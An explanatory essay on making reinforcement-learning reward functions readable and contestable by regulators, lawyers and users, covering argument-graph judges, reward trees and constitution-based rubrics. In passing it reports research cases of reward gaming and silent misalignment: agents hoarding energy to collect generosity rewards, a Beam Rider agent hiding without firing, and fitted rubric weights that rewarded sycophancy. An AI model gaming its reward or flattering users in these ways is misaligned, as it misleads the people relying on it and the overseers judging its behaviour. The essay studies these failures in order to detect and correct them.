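# Can regulators, lawyers and lay users read and contest an AI system's reward function?

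## What is a reward function, and why would outsiders want to read one?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does. The system acts, a rule called the reward function returns a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to do more of whatever earned high numbers. Programs that beat people at Go and StarCraft learned this way, and chatbot developers use the same method to shape how their models answer. Because training pushes a system towards whatever the reward function scores highly, some researchers want to write the function in a form that regulators, lawyers and ordinary users could read. Outsiders could then see what the system is being trained to do, and object if they dislike it.

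### How a reward trains an agent

Rémy Chaput's thesis, which studied how to train programs to respect moral values, uses the example of households that share a small power plant with their neighbours. *The SmartGrid use-case*, a page of documentation for the simulation software, describes the setup. Every building has a battery and an agent, a program that decides what to do with energy. At each time step the agent receives eleven numbers, including the hour, the energy available from the local plant, the charge in its own battery and how equally the neighbours fared a moment ago. It then picks an action made up of six quantities of energy: how much to consume from the plant, consume from the battery, store, give back, buy from the national grid and sell to it.

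Somebody now has to score the action. One of the scores in *Learning behaviours*, the fourth chapter of Chaput's thesis, is for fairness:

reward = (1 − H(everyone's comfort)) − (1 − H(everyone's comfort except this agent's))

Comfort measures how far a building's consumption meets its need. H is the Hoover index, a standard measure of inequality that gives the share of the total that would have to be redistributed to make everyone equal. The formula therefore compares inequality in the neighbourhood with and without this one agent. Suppose two neighbours both have a comfort of 0.5. If the agent also ends up at 0.5, its reward is 0. If it ends up at either 1.0 or 0.2, its reward is −0.17. A household might want to know that the formula can penalise an agent as heavily for having less comfort than its neighbours as for having more. The formula would also count a neighbourhood where every building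 has a comfort of 0.1 as perfectly fair.

The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses: for each set of observations, a probability for each possible action. Training changes the policy. Chaput's algorithm keeps a table with a row for each type of situation and a column for each type of action, and every cell Q(s, a) holds an estimate of the reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each step the algorithm revises the cell. Leaving out the terms that spread the revision to similar situations, the update is

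Q(s, a) ← α [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)] + (1 − α) Q(s, a)

where r is the reward that just came in, s′ is the situation the action led to, α sets how fast new experience overwrites old, and γ discounts later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. An action that earns little now can still have a high estimate if it leads somewhere good. The agent picks actions with high estimates more often while still trying the others, and over thousands of steps its expected reward (the average over all the chance involved) rises. In a simulated neighbourhood of 26 buildings with an averaged daily pattern of demand, agents trained on the fairness formula scored 1.00 out of 1 on average over ten runs.

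### Rewards written by hand, learned, and rewritten

A person wrote the fairness formula by hand. Anyone who reads it sees the actual scoring rule, but reading it takes some mathematics. In *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, the fifth chapter of the thesis, Chaput says one reason to look for another format is that mathematical functions are hard for regulators, subject experts and lay users to follow.

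Many tasks have no formula at all. Nobody can write down an equation for a helpful answer to a question about tax, or about grief. Developers then learn the reward from people's choices, and Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, describe the usual recipe. A person looks at two examples of behaviour and says which is better. People find this easier than giving absolute marks, and their answers vary less. The learning algorithm gives each example a total score G and assumes that the chance of a person preferring B to A depends on the gap between the scores. Without the constant that sets how noisy the choices are, the assumption reads

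P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(G(A) − G(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the chance that a person chooses B is 50%. It rises to 73% if B's score is 1 higher and to 95% if it is 3 higher. The algorithm adjusts the scores until they give a high probability to the choices people actually made. The result is a reward model, usually a neural network, which consists of a great many numerical weights and contains no rule that anyone could look up.

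Chatbot developers apply the same approach to text. According to *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field (Wu, 2025), annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark one as chosen and the other as rejected. Another AI model can replace the annotators. Developers use a large set of these pairs to train a reward model that can score any response, then train the chatbot further to favour high-scoring responses. One widespread method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, which leaves no separate reward function for outsiders to request.

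A learned reward can also go wrong without anybody noticing. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to reproduce the reward in a toy game, where an agent crosses a small grid and earns 1 for covering a goal square. The network closely matched the true reward in ordinary play, but it had learned to give a high score whenever no goal square was visible. Both rules give the same score as long as the goal disappears only when the agent stands on it. When the researchers deleted the goal from the image, the network returned a score close to 1 for an agent that had not reached it. They found this with heat maps of the pixels that influenced the score and with hand-made test images, which are tools for specialists.

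This explains the interest in a third kind of object, a readable account that someone draws up from a finished reward model, such as a decision tree or a list of principles. Fidelity is how closely such an account agrees with the original. Michaud and colleagues cite earlier work that fitted decision trees to a reward function, but they object that the simplified version may leave out the failures that an auditor is looking for. The trees of Bewley and colleagues avoid this problem because their algorithm learns the reward as a tree from the start, so the tree is itself the reward function. The trees have about 20 end points, each with a reward value.

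Discussions of "interpretable rewards" often fail to distinguish handwritten rules and learned decision trees, which are used to train the system, from summaries of a reward function produced after the fact. The difference matters greatly to anyone who wants to contest a reward function, because an objection to a line in a summary may apply only to the summary and not to what trains the system.

### Rubrics, graders and constitutions

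Recent proposals for chatbots mostly use ordinary language. A rubric is a list of written criteria, often weighted, for scoring a response. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the basic calculation, which is to score the response on each criterion, multiply each score by the criterion's weight, and add the results. A grader, usually a language model, reads the response and returns a number. A constitution, or model specification, is a document in which a developer publishes how its model should behave. It applies to every conversation, whereas developers may generate a new rubric for each prompt.

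*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that combines the three. The researchers started from the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude and had a language model break it into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. They then estimated weights for 89 of these from AI rankings of sample responses. The resulting reward can be laid out as a table, which revealed that the fitted weights rewarded sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researchers then corrected this.

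Still, the table is only part of the reward. What counts as "excessively harsh" in a given reply depends on the grader, which in this experiment was the same model the researchers were training. A reader can inspect the criterion's wording and weight, but the grader is a neural network like any other.

### What reading a reward leaves out

A resident might ask why the agent bought two kilowatt-hours at six o'clock yesterday. The reward function gives part of the answer, since it shows what would have scored well at that time. It does not show what the agent had learned by then, or whether the purchase was one of the random trials that training requires.

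Reading the trained system itself is a larger job than reading its reward function. In the settings that worked best for one of Chaput's algorithms, the table behind the policy holds 1,296 estimates in 144 rows and 9 columns, and each row and column stands for a further list of numbers, whereas the fairness formula takes one line. Michaud and colleagues expect this gap to widen as systems improve, because goals tend to stay simpler than the means of reaching them. They borrow an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict a single turn but can predict where the car will end up. Watching the agent is not an easy substitute for reading the system, since *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), a paper on how users judge retrained systems, cites earlier research suggesting that a few samples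 of behaviour cannot easily sum up a policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accordingly gives readable rewards their own heading, as part of a readable description of the task.

Michaud and colleagues grant that the airport argument has a limit. Training can fail, so that the policy does not do what the reward favours. Reading the reward helps to tell a bad goal from a good goal that the system learned badly, but it cannot show that the learning worked.

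### Three readers

A regulator wants to check compliance. If the rules for the neighbourhood forbid an operator to favour some households over others, the regulator needs to know whether anything in the score does so, preferably before the system goes live. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper, proposes that developers write a document for this purpose in advance, setting out what the system optimises and the risks of that choice. The blank form in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has fields for the system's owner, the goal of the training, the dates during which the reward function is active and a contact address.

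A lawyer reads a reward function on behalf of a client, such as a household that keeps running short while its neighbours do not. To find grounds for an objection, the lawyer looks for a term, weight or threshold that explains the shortage and that somebody could have set differently. The function's exact content therefore matters, and so does the name of the person responsible.

The user may have no complaint and only want to know what the training pushes the agent towards. The shared grid simulation has four moral values, and *The SmartGrid use-case* explains how they conflict when energy is scarce. An agent that consumes all it needs may leave a neighbour short, which goes against inclusiveness. Buying from the national grid instead goes against environmental sustainability and perhaps affordability. Consuming less reduces the household's own comfort, which the designers count under security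 of supply. A user would want to know which of these values the agent is trained to sacrifice. A rough picture might be enough for that, but it would be of little use to the lawyer.

### The claim, in five steps

Chaput replaces the mathematical formula with an argument graph, a diagram whose nodes are arguments about an action and whose arrows show which argument attacks which. The reward depends on the arguments that survive these attacks. In the chapter on symbolic judgments, he writes that non-developers, including regulators, lawyers, ethicists and lay users, "can look at the graph and get a glimpse of the judgment function". His formal definitions use "judgment function" for the step that turns the surviving arguments into a number, which the graph does not show, but here he seems to mean the scoring of conduct more loosely. He thinks this glimpse is worthwhile because a reward measures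 the distance from the behaviour its designers expect, and so describes that behaviour. An earlier chapter, *Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain*, lists a reward function that humans can scrutinise as a main goal of the work.

Chaput's word "glimpse" is modest, and he says he did not test with human subjects whether graphs are easier for lay people than rules. Outsiders would need much more than a glimpse to hold a system to account with such a graph. The hope that they could do so depends on five separate claims, all of which must be true. For example, a regulator with full legal access to a neural network may still learn nothing from it, and even a very clear rubric doesn't help users if the developer never releases it.

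1. **Someone can write the reward in readable form.** For the fairness formula this is easy. For a reward model trained on a mass of comparisons it is a technical problem, and a solution may cost fidelity.

2. **Non-specialists understand the form.** A diagram that looks simple to its designer may not be simple to a lawyer who has never seen one like it. Understanding here means getting the content right, which is more than finding the page clear.

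3. **They can predict behaviour and find faults from it.** A reader may see that the fairness formula ignores the total amount of comfort and still not know whether the agents will leave everyone cold. The reverse also happens. In the toy game of Michaud and colleagues, agents trained on the faulty reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even after the researchers added a second goal square. The fault would have mattered in a game with some object that makes the goals vanish, because the agent would have headed straight for it.

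4. **The readable reward is what really steers the system.** A summary may be inaccurate, a grader may apply a criterion in a way its wording does not suggest, and a developer may publish a constitution and train on something else besides.

5. **Readers can obtain the reward and contest it.** To contest, in the sense that matters here, is to raise a specific objection to how a system scores conduct, before someone who can change it. That takes access, which depends partly on what the law grants to whom, and it takes an addressee with the power to rewrite the rule and retrain the system.

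## How does a rule set or argument graph produce a reward?

Chaput's thesis offers two replacements for the one-line fairness formula, one using logic rules and the other argument graphs. Both give each moral value in the neighbourhood its own judging agent, a small program that checks what a household's agent has just done and returns a number. A final step merges these numbers because the learning algorithm accepts only a single reward. The judging agents can score an action without being given the best one in advance. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* explains that nobody can compute whether an excellent action now is worth taking if it rules out good actions later. The designers therefore write rules that judge only the present step, and the household agents learn to account for later effects during training.

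### Rules that score each part of an action

Chaput calls the rule-based design LAJIMA, short for Logic-based Agents for JudgIng Morally-embedded Actions. A judge first turns the agent's raw numbers into named statements, so an observation of 0.23 for comfort becomes "comfort(0.23)". The judge also scales actions to the size of the building. If a household has a range of 2,500 watt-hours and its agent picks 0.78 for consumption from the local plant, the statement records 1,950 watt-hours.

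The judge then applies its rules. In one example for environmental sustainability, buying no more than 100 watts from the national grid supports the value, and buying more defeats it. Each of the six quantities in an action gets a label: moral, immoral, or neutral if no rule applies. The judge counts the labels and computes

judge's number = moral / (moral + immoral)

If every label is neutral, the number is 0.5. The reward is the average of the judges' numbers. Chaput works through a simplified case with two judges and an action of three parts:

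| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Judge's number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | moral | neutral | neutral | 1 / (1 + 0) = 1 |
| Judge 2 | immoral | immoral | moral | 1 / (1 + 2) = 1/3 |

The average of 1 and 1/3 is 2/3, and the agent receives that as its reward.

Anyone who has the rules could repeat this calculation by hand, which nobody can do with a neural reward model. But the arithmetic has effects that no rule states. The formula ignores neutral labels, so Judge 1 gives full marks with only one of the three parts labelled moral, just as it would if all three were. The reward of 2/3 also doesn't show that the judges disagree about Part 1, since two judges who each returned 2/3 would have produced the same reward.

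### Arguments that attack each other

Benoît Alcaraz, Olivier Boissier, Chaput and Christopher Leturc presented the second design in *AJAR* (2023). Here the designers draw a graph for each moral value, containing every argument that might bear on it. A pro is an argument that the action respected the value, and a con is an argument that it did not. Neutral arguments count for neither side and are included to attack other arguments.

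When an agent acts, the judge first works out which arguments apply. Every argument has a condition that is true or false in the current state of the neighbourhood. Suppose the graph contains "consumed 10% more than the average", "consumed 20% more" and "consumed 30% more". If the agent consumed 27% more, the first two are active, and the judge drops the third along with any arrows leading from it.

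Next the judge resolves the attacks. Chaput's example has three arguments:

- "The agent did not consume too much."
- "The agent consumed more than the average", which attacks the first.
- "The agent had been in short supply for several time steps", which attacks the second.

Nothing attacks the argument about short supply, so the judge accepts it and rejects the one about the average. The claim that the agent did not consume too much then has no attackers left, so the judge accepts it too. In general, the judge accepts every argument that has no attackers left, rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. The accepted arguments form the grounded extension.

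Chaput chose the grounded extension over other ways of deciding which arguments survive because every graph has exactly one and a computer can find it quickly. Some of the alternatives leave several candidate sets, and somebody has to choose between them. The grounded extension is cautious, so if two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either of them, it accepts neither. A newcomer to such diagrams might well not guess this. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis that builds on AJAR, Alcaraz (2026) warns that the grounded extension can lead to undesired behaviour in graphs with mutual attacks or loops, and recommends a different convention for them.

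Finally, the judgment function turns the accepted arguments into a number. The simplest version uses the ratio from LAJIMA, with pros and cons instead of moral and immoral labels.

Chaput illustrates the use of attacks with an agent that has learned to hoard energy at one step so that it can give it away at the next and be rewarded for generosity. If the designers consider this a problem, they can add an argument that attacks the argument for generosity and becomes active when the agent stored a lot of energy at the previous step.

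The following small graph for inclusiveness is an illustration and does not come from the thesis. It has two pros, "gave energy to the neighbours" and "has a comfort close to the average", and one con, "consumed more than the average". When all three are active and none attacks another, the reward is 2 / (2 + 1) = 2/3. If the neutral argument "hoarded energy earlier" becomes active, it defeats "gave energy to the neighbours", which leaves one pro and one con, and the reward falls to 1/2. The designers could also include "had been short of energy for several steps" as an attack on the hoarding argument. A household in that position would then get its pro back, and its reward would return to 2/3.

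In this graph, hoarding cancels the credit for giving but adds no blame. If the designers had also labelled hoarding a con, the reward would have dropped to 1/3. A household could argue about whether hoarding should be a con, or whether a shortage should excuse it, without doing any mathematics. This is the best case for the format, since each objection corresponds to a specific part of the graph that someone could change.

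The judges also keep a record that helps explain the rewards. A series of rewards such as 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 suggests that something odd is happening but doesn't show what. Listing the arguments active at each step ("stored too much energy", then "gave a lot of energy") beside the rewards makes the trick fairly clear. According to *ajar.judging_agent.JudgingAgent*, a page of the software's documentation, each judge stores which arguments it accepted at the last step and how often it has accepted each one overall. A lawyer acting for one household would probably find that log more useful than the graph.

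### What the drawing leaves out

A regulator given only the drawing of the argument graph would see a node called "hoarded energy earlier", but not the amount that counts as hoarding. The threshold might be half a battery or nine tenths of one, and it is set in the code behind the node. The drawing also leaves out the data behind the conditions. LAJIMA's judges use only what the judged agent observed, while AJAR's judges use data from every building, which allows comparisons with the average. Chaput acknowledges that using this wider data may reduce residents' privacy. It also means that a household could not fully check its own score without figures drawn from its neighbours' consumption.

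The counting formula is also absent. The software sets it separately from the graph, and Chaput tried five versions. *Source code for ajar.judgment* contains all five, so it is easy to apply each one to the illustration above. The figures assume that the graph has no other pros or cons and that three is the most the judge has ever accepted at once.

| Formula | How it counts | Reward without hoarding | Reward with hoarding |
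|---|---|---|---|
| simple | pros / (pros + cons) | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| diff | accepted share of all pros, minus accepted share of all cons | 0 | −0.50 |
| ratio | (pros² − cons²) / most pros and cons ever accepted at once | 1 | 0 |
| grad | starts at 0.5, rises with each pro, falls with each con | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| offset | (1 + pros) / (1 + cons), capped at 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rows use different scales, so rewards can only be compared within a row. Adding the hoarding argument lowers the reward in four rows. It has no effect under "offset", because that formula gives the maximum reward whenever there are at least as many pros as cons. Under that formula, a regulator who had insisted on adding the argument would see it on the revised drawing, but the reward in this situation would not change.

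The other formulas also have quirks, most of which Chaput points out. "Simple" gives the same reward for three pros as for four if there are no cons. "Diff" can never give the maximum reward if some of the pros cannot be active together. "Ratio" divides by a running maximum that may rise during training, so the same conduct can earn 1/2 early on and 1/3 later, which would confuse two households comparing scores from different months.

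AJAR then merges the judges' numbers into one reward. Averaging the two numbers from the LAJIMA example, 1 and 1/3, gives 2/3, but AJAR can also use the minimum, which gives 1/3 from the same graphs. Chaput tries the minimum to stop an agent from neglecting one value and making up for it on the others. The drawback is that a single badly built graph can limit the reward. If a flaw keeps one judge from ever returning more than 0.2, the reward stays at or below 0.2 however much the agent improves elsewhere. To avoid this, Chaput proposes drawing one judge's number at random, with better odds for the low ones, so identical conduct can earn different rewards. For judges at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, his formula picks the 0.1 three times out of four.

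AJAR keeps each value in a separate graph, and no arrow runs from one graph to another. This lets designers add or remove a value without rethinking every argument. But it also means that a consideration of affordability can never counter one of sustainability, so the trade-off between the two is made entirely in the merging step. A household that buys cheap power from the national grid because it cannot afford anything else might want to object to that trade-off, but would not find it in the graphs.

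Alcaraz, who helped to build AJAR, now describes the way it merges the judges' outputs as "largely arbitrary". In his restatement, the merging step also includes the reward for the agent's ordinary task, so the graphs supply only part of the final reward. Chaput was also dissatisfied with merging, because it settles conflicts between values before the agent can recognise them. *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, the last chapter of his thesis, describes the alternative he built, in which the agent receives a separate reward for each value and its user sets a minimum for each. When no available action meets all the minimums, the user chooses an action, and the agent repeats that choice in similar situations. This gives users a real say in how their own agent behaves, but not in the rules that the judges apply.

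The missing conditions, formula and merging rule would be easy to supply. They are short pieces of code, and a designer could print them beside the graph with a sentence explaining each. These designs therefore satisfy the first step of the claim, that someone can write the reward in readable form, but only if outsiders receive the whole calculation and not just the graph.

### The price in learning

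Rules and arguments are either on or off, which makes them hard to learn from. In Chaput's example, a judge approves of an agent if it consumes no more than 10% above the average. An agent that was 20% above the average tries something new and ends up 12% above. This is an improvement, but the agent is still over the threshold, so its reward stays the same and the learning algorithm gets no signal to continue in that direction.

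A formula avoids the problem. If the reward is 1.1 times the average minus the agent's consumption, and the average is 1,000 watt-hours, the same improvement raises the reward from −100 to −20. (Chaput writes the subtraction the other way round, which, taken literally as a reward, would pay the agent to consume more. It is a slip in a passing example, but it does support his view that formulas are easy to misread.)

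Designers can reduce the problem by adding thresholds. With arguments at 10%, 20% and 30%, an agent that comes down from 27% to 12% removes one con, but an agent that comes down from 19% to 12% removes none. One argument for every percentage point from 10 to 30 would catch nearly all such improvements, but it would take 21 nodes to describe a single quantity, and the graph would lose much of its appeal to a lay reader. Chaput suggests weighted arguments instead, where an attack reduces an argument's weight without necessarily removing it. This should help the agent, but a lawyer probably couldn't still work out the result by eye, since crossing out nodes and counting the rest would no longer be enough.

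The experiments used the simulated neighbourhood of 26 buildings and a larger one of 101, with ten runs for each scenario. Under LAJIMA, agents trained on affordability or on security of supply alone scored close to 1. Agents trained on inclusiveness scored about 0.5, the same number a judge returns when it labels everything neutral. The size of the neighbourhood made no significant difference. Under AJAR, agents scored above 0.9 in every scenario, with every formula and every way of merging the judges. Chaput attributes AJAR's advantage to finer gradations in the reward, since designers can include as many arguments as they like, whereas LAJIMA has one label for each part of the action. He also concedes that his LAJIMA rules were perhaps too naive.

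Each of these scores is the average reward at the end of a simulation, and the judges themselves assign that reward. A high score means that the agents learned to satisfy their judges. This is a fair test of whether agents can learn from rules and graphs at all, but it is weak evidence that one design is better than the other, because the two designs calculate rewards differently. (Under "offset", an agent gets full marks as long as its cons never outnumber its pros.) The scores also don't measure whether a resident would find the behaviour fair. The researchers chose the values and wrote the rules on their own. Chaput says that such choices should involve users, other stakeholders and moral philosophers, and that field experiments should check the agents' decisions with people.

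Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2023), in *Apprentissage de comportements éthiques multi-valeurs par combinaison d’agents juges symboliques*, report that agents went on complying when the judges' rules changed. In some runs, agents began with the affordability judge alone, and the researchers switched on the others at steps 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to contest a reward, because if an objection leads to a new rule, agents can learn to follow it, at least in a simulation.

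### Are graphs easier to read than rules?

Chaput accepts that logic rules and argument graphs can in principle express the same things, but he argues that graphs are easier to use, based partly on the example of MYCIN, a medical expert system from Stanford. MYCIN used rules much like LAJIMA's and could explain a conclusion by listing the rules it had applied. Doctors still found it hard to understand, and harder to add their own knowledge to it. Chaput expects a graph to do better because it shows the attacks as a kind of map, and because a domain expert can change it by adding a node and drawing an arrow. He also provides a web app for drawing such graphs, which he lists among his projects in *argumentation*.

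MYCIN is a good reason to doubt that a list of rules is self-explanatory, but a much weaker reason to trust graphs. AJAR's record of active arguments resembles MYCIN's list of applied rules, so doctors who struggled with the list might also struggle with the record. The comparison with LAJIMA is also somewhat biased towards graphs, because LAJIMA's rules are program code. It would be fairer to compare graphs with the same rules written in plain sentences, with the exceptions spelled out.

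The strength of the claim also varies between texts. Chaput and colleagues list accessibility to non-experts among the advantages of their rule-based judges. In the thesis chapter on the two designs, Chaput says only that graphs "may be easier" for lay users, and leaves this untested. In the concluding chapter, Chaput argues, without new evidence, that graphs are easier for users and regulators to grasp. Other researchers have run experiments on how people read argument graphs, but the claim remains a hypothesis for AJAR.

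Alcaraz's thesis gives some further reason for caution. It describes a newer system in which programs representing different stakeholders, such as a user and a manufacturer, argue over whether a norm applies. Alcaraz thinks argumentation helps people follow logical reasoning, but he writes that these formal dialogues are hard for non-experts who just want an explanation from their smart home. He suggests using a language model as the interface and keeping a formal transcript for checking. He is discussing dialogues, not AJAR's graphs, but both use the same system of attacks and defences. A language model would also bring back the problem of fidelity, since the user would be reading a paraphrase.

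A French project led by the SyCoSMA research team plans to test whether non-specialists understand AJAR's judgments. Its project page, *ECIÉA*, gives the dates as January 2026 to December 2027 and lists regulators and users among the people to whom an AI system's behaviour should be explained. Chaput (2026), in the January slides *Vers l’explication du comportement d’agents IA éthiquement alignés*, divides the work into two student internships. The first, in 2026, is to improve AJAR with graded arguments, which hold to a degree, and so deals with the threshold problem. The second, in 2027, is to explain rewards to people through a structured dialogue and to design the experiment with non-specialists.

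The project has moved from the power grid to a simpler simulation, where gardeners plant and sell flowers on polluted ground while trying to earn money, reduce pollution and keep a variety of species. When Chaput gave the talk, the gardeners' rewards still came from ordinary formulas, and the argument-based rewards had not been written yet.

SyCoSMA's page reports no results. The four researchers behind AJAR also have a newer paper, *Combining Formal Argumentation and Reinforcement Learning*, for the 2026 ICAART conference on agents and AI. In January, Chaput's slides listed it as forthcoming, and in March, Alcaraz's thesis still listed it as in press. Neither mentions a user study for it. The 2027 internship's stated goal is to design the experiment, and the slides give no date for running it.

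## How can a reward learned from preferences be made readable?

Chaput and his colleagues could write down rules and arguments because they had already decided what good conduct was. Chatbot developers usually start with comparisons and want a reward that agrees with them. To get something readable, they can either fit a readable model, such as a decision tree or a table of weights, to the comparisons and train the system on that, or fit a neural network as usual and write a description of it afterwards.

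The first way is more useful to someone who objects to the reward, because a developer can fix the reward directly by correcting a bad branch in the tree. Correcting a line in a description of a network has no effect on training unless the developer also changes or replaces the network.

### Reward trees

A reward tree sorts each moment of behaviour with yes-or-no questions and gives every moment in the same group the same reward. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, introduced the method. Their smallest example has one number for the situation, s, one for the action, a, and three leaves, or end points:

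- If s is below 0.5, the reward is −1.
- If s is at least 0.5 and a is below 0.6, the reward is 0.
- If s is at least 0.5 and a is at least 0.6, the reward is 1.

An agent that spends two time steps in the first leaf, three in the second and five in the third earns −2 + 0 + 5 = 3.

Fitting such a tree to comparisons is harder than reading it, because people compare whole stretches of behaviour and the tree needs a reward for each moment. Bewley and colleagues, who worked with simulated jets, do it in four stages:

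1. The algorithm gives each flight a total score, chosen to explain which flights won their comparisons.
2. It divides each total evenly over the flight's time steps. The reward at a leaf is the average over the steps that fall into it. If one flight is worth 1 per step and another 0, a leaf with three steps from the first and one from the second gets a reward of 0.75.
3. It grows the tree by trying every possible question at every leaf and keeping the one that most reduces the number of comparisons the tree gets wrong.
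4. It prunes the tree, removing questions that add little accuracy for their size.

Dividing credit evenly in the second stage is convenient, but it rewards everything that happened during a good flight, including things that had nothing to do with its success. Bewley and Lecue found this problem with a simulated car that had to reach a randomly placed goal, using comparisons from a survey of 62 people. The car always started facing right, so most of the successful runs in the data drove straight ahead. The resulting tree sensibly rewarded being near the goal, but it also penalised leaving a narrow strip around the starting line and, inside the strip, rewarded facing away from the goal. Some of the trained cars never headed for the goal, and the researchers could identify the exact questions responsible.

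A moon-landing task, in which one participant supplied all the comparisons, gave a clearer case. The first tree rewarded the lander for being close to the ground at any speed, and the lander crashed. The researchers then spread the same number of comparisons over a longer period of training, so the participant could react to what the agent was doing. The second tree penalised a fast descent, and the landings became softer. Someone who knows nothing about machine learning could plausibly object to a reward that ignores landing speed, although the participant was asked to compare landings, not to read trees.

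Trees also let a reader trace a reward back to the comparisons behind it. Bewley and colleagues analysed a tree with 17 leaves for a task where one jet chases another. One leaf covers flying too low, and its very low reward is based on 30 time steps from four flights. In 49 comparisons between a flight that had entered this leaf and one that had entered the neighbouring leaf instead, the second flight was preferred every time. A lawyer who disputed a rule could ask for the record of comparisons behind it and find out how many judgments support the rule and who made them.

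In this experiment, a computer program rather than a person chose the winner of each comparison, by applying a known formula. Bewley and colleagues left tests with real people for later. They found that the program could give the wrong answer about 20% of the time before performance dropped much. Because they knew the formula, they could also check the tree, which was the best of ten for the task. Its rewards had a correlation of 0.903 with the true ones. The tree included the formula's altitude limit of 50 but not its ideal distance of 20 from the other jet (the smallest distance it tested for was 43.3), and it included features that the formula doesn't use.

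On all three flying tasks, agents trained on readable reward trees performed worse than agents trained on neural network rewards. The tree-trained agents fell short of agents trained on the true reward formula by 4% to 12% of the gap between good flying and random flying.

### Silent misalignment

The trees above ask about named measurements such as altitude. A video frame has thousands of pixels and no such names. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, therefore let the algorithm invent the questions. At each fork of their trees, a weighted sum of the inputs gives a probability of going left. The reward is then an average over all the leaves:

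reward(x) = sum over leaves of [probability that x reaches the leaf × reward at the leaf]

If an input has an 80% chance of reaching a leaf worth 1 and a 20% chance of reaching a leaf worth 0, its reward is the weighted average, 0.8. Small changes to the weights now produce small changes in the reward. This makes the tree "differentiable", so developers can train the whole tree at once with the methods they use for neural networks. After training, they can keep the average or switch to a hard version, which uses only the most probable leaf and would give this input a reward of 1. The hard version is the readable one because a single path through the tree determines the reward.

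Kalra and Brown first tried this on CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart slides along a track while balancing a pole. In their version, the true reward is 1 for each time step when the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre. They generated examples from an agent that moved at random, had a program compare them by the true reward, and fitted a tree with three questions and four leaves. A random agent drops the pole long before the cart runs off the track, so the examples contained almost no information about the track's limits. The tree's questions were mostly about the pole's angle, and it had no clear boundary for the cart's position.

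Agents trained on this tree did perfectly in the usual test, which starts the cart near the centre. The researchers then started it at the edge of the permitted range. The figures are average scores out of 200 over ten training runs:

| Reward used in training | Usual start | Start at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |
| Tree, hard version | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |

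Kalra and Brown use the term silent misalignment for an agent that behaves well for the wrong reason, which an ordinary test doesn't reveal. The neural network had the same fault, but they discovered it only by training an agent and changing its starting position. With the tree, they could see the problem beforehand. This is good evidence that a readable reward can reveal what a test of behaviour misses. But Kalra and Brown had written the true reward, so they knew the tree should include a question about position. Someone who has only the tree would find it much harder to notice that a rule is missing.

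They found two more cases in Atari games. In Breakout, where the player earns points by knocking out bricks with a ball, the tree rewarded the sight of missing bricks and apparently not the moment of hitting one. In Beam Rider, it gave no reward when the player destroyed an enemy ship. Destroying a ship produces a yellow flash, but so does losing a life, and the algorithm seems to have confused the two. Agents trained on this reward moved to one side of the screen and stayed alive without firing.

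The questions in these trees are patterns of pixels, which can't be written as sentences. The researchers sorted game frames by their probability of going left, looked at the two extremes, and inferred what the question must be. This inference can be wrong, which brings back some of the uncertainty that a readable reward was supposed to remove. They also report that a tree for a grid of handwritten digits was hard to interpret, although its depth of four gives it only 16 leaves, about as many as the 17-leaf tree for the jets. The number of leaves is thus a poor guide to readability when one tree tests whether the altitude is below 50 and the other tests for patterns of pixels.

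The readable version also fell behind the neural network as tasks became harder. In Breakout, the average score over the middle half of the results was 48.9 for a neural network, 29.3 for the best tree that averaged over its leaves, and 16.6 for the best hard tree. A developer under commercial pressure would probably not choose the hard tree.

### A constitution as a table of weights

Kalra and Brown left language models to future work. For chatbots, a readable reward is naturally built from written criteria, and the most complete attempt so far is the framework that Gaebler and colleagues published in September 2026. They drew 329 items from Claude's constitution, each with a definition, a scoring scale, grading notes and its source passage. One item covers staying firm when a user argues cleverly for crossing an absolute limit. A response scores 0 if the model stays firm, 1 if it wavers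 ("just this once") and 2 if it treats the argument as potentially decisive.

The researchers wanted every item to measure one behaviour in one direction, so that its weight would have a clear meaning. A single item on political balance cannot distinguish a response that argues both sides well from one that argues neither, so they replaced it with two items, one for how fully a response develops left-leaning arguments and one for right-leaning arguments.

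The reward for a response y to a prompt x is a weighted sum:

reward(x, y) = w₁ · s₁(x, y) + w₂ · s₂(x, y) + … + w₈₉ · s₈₉(x, y)

Each s is the grader's score on one item, and each w is that item's weight. The sum includes only 89 items because the other 240 hardly ever distinguished one response from another in these experiments. A regulator who received the full rubric would need to know which items were active, since the rest had no influence on this reward.

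This example scores one response on three items, using made-up weights. A user says they really like a poem and asks the model to rate it out of 5. The model gives it a 5. To score sycophancy, the grader runs the model again on the prompt without the user's opinion, and this time the model gives the poem a 4. The rubric scores sycophancy from 0 to 4, and a shift in the rating counts as 2.

| Item | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
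|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with the user's final goals | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Overstating certainty | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sycophancy | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Reward | | | 1.3 |

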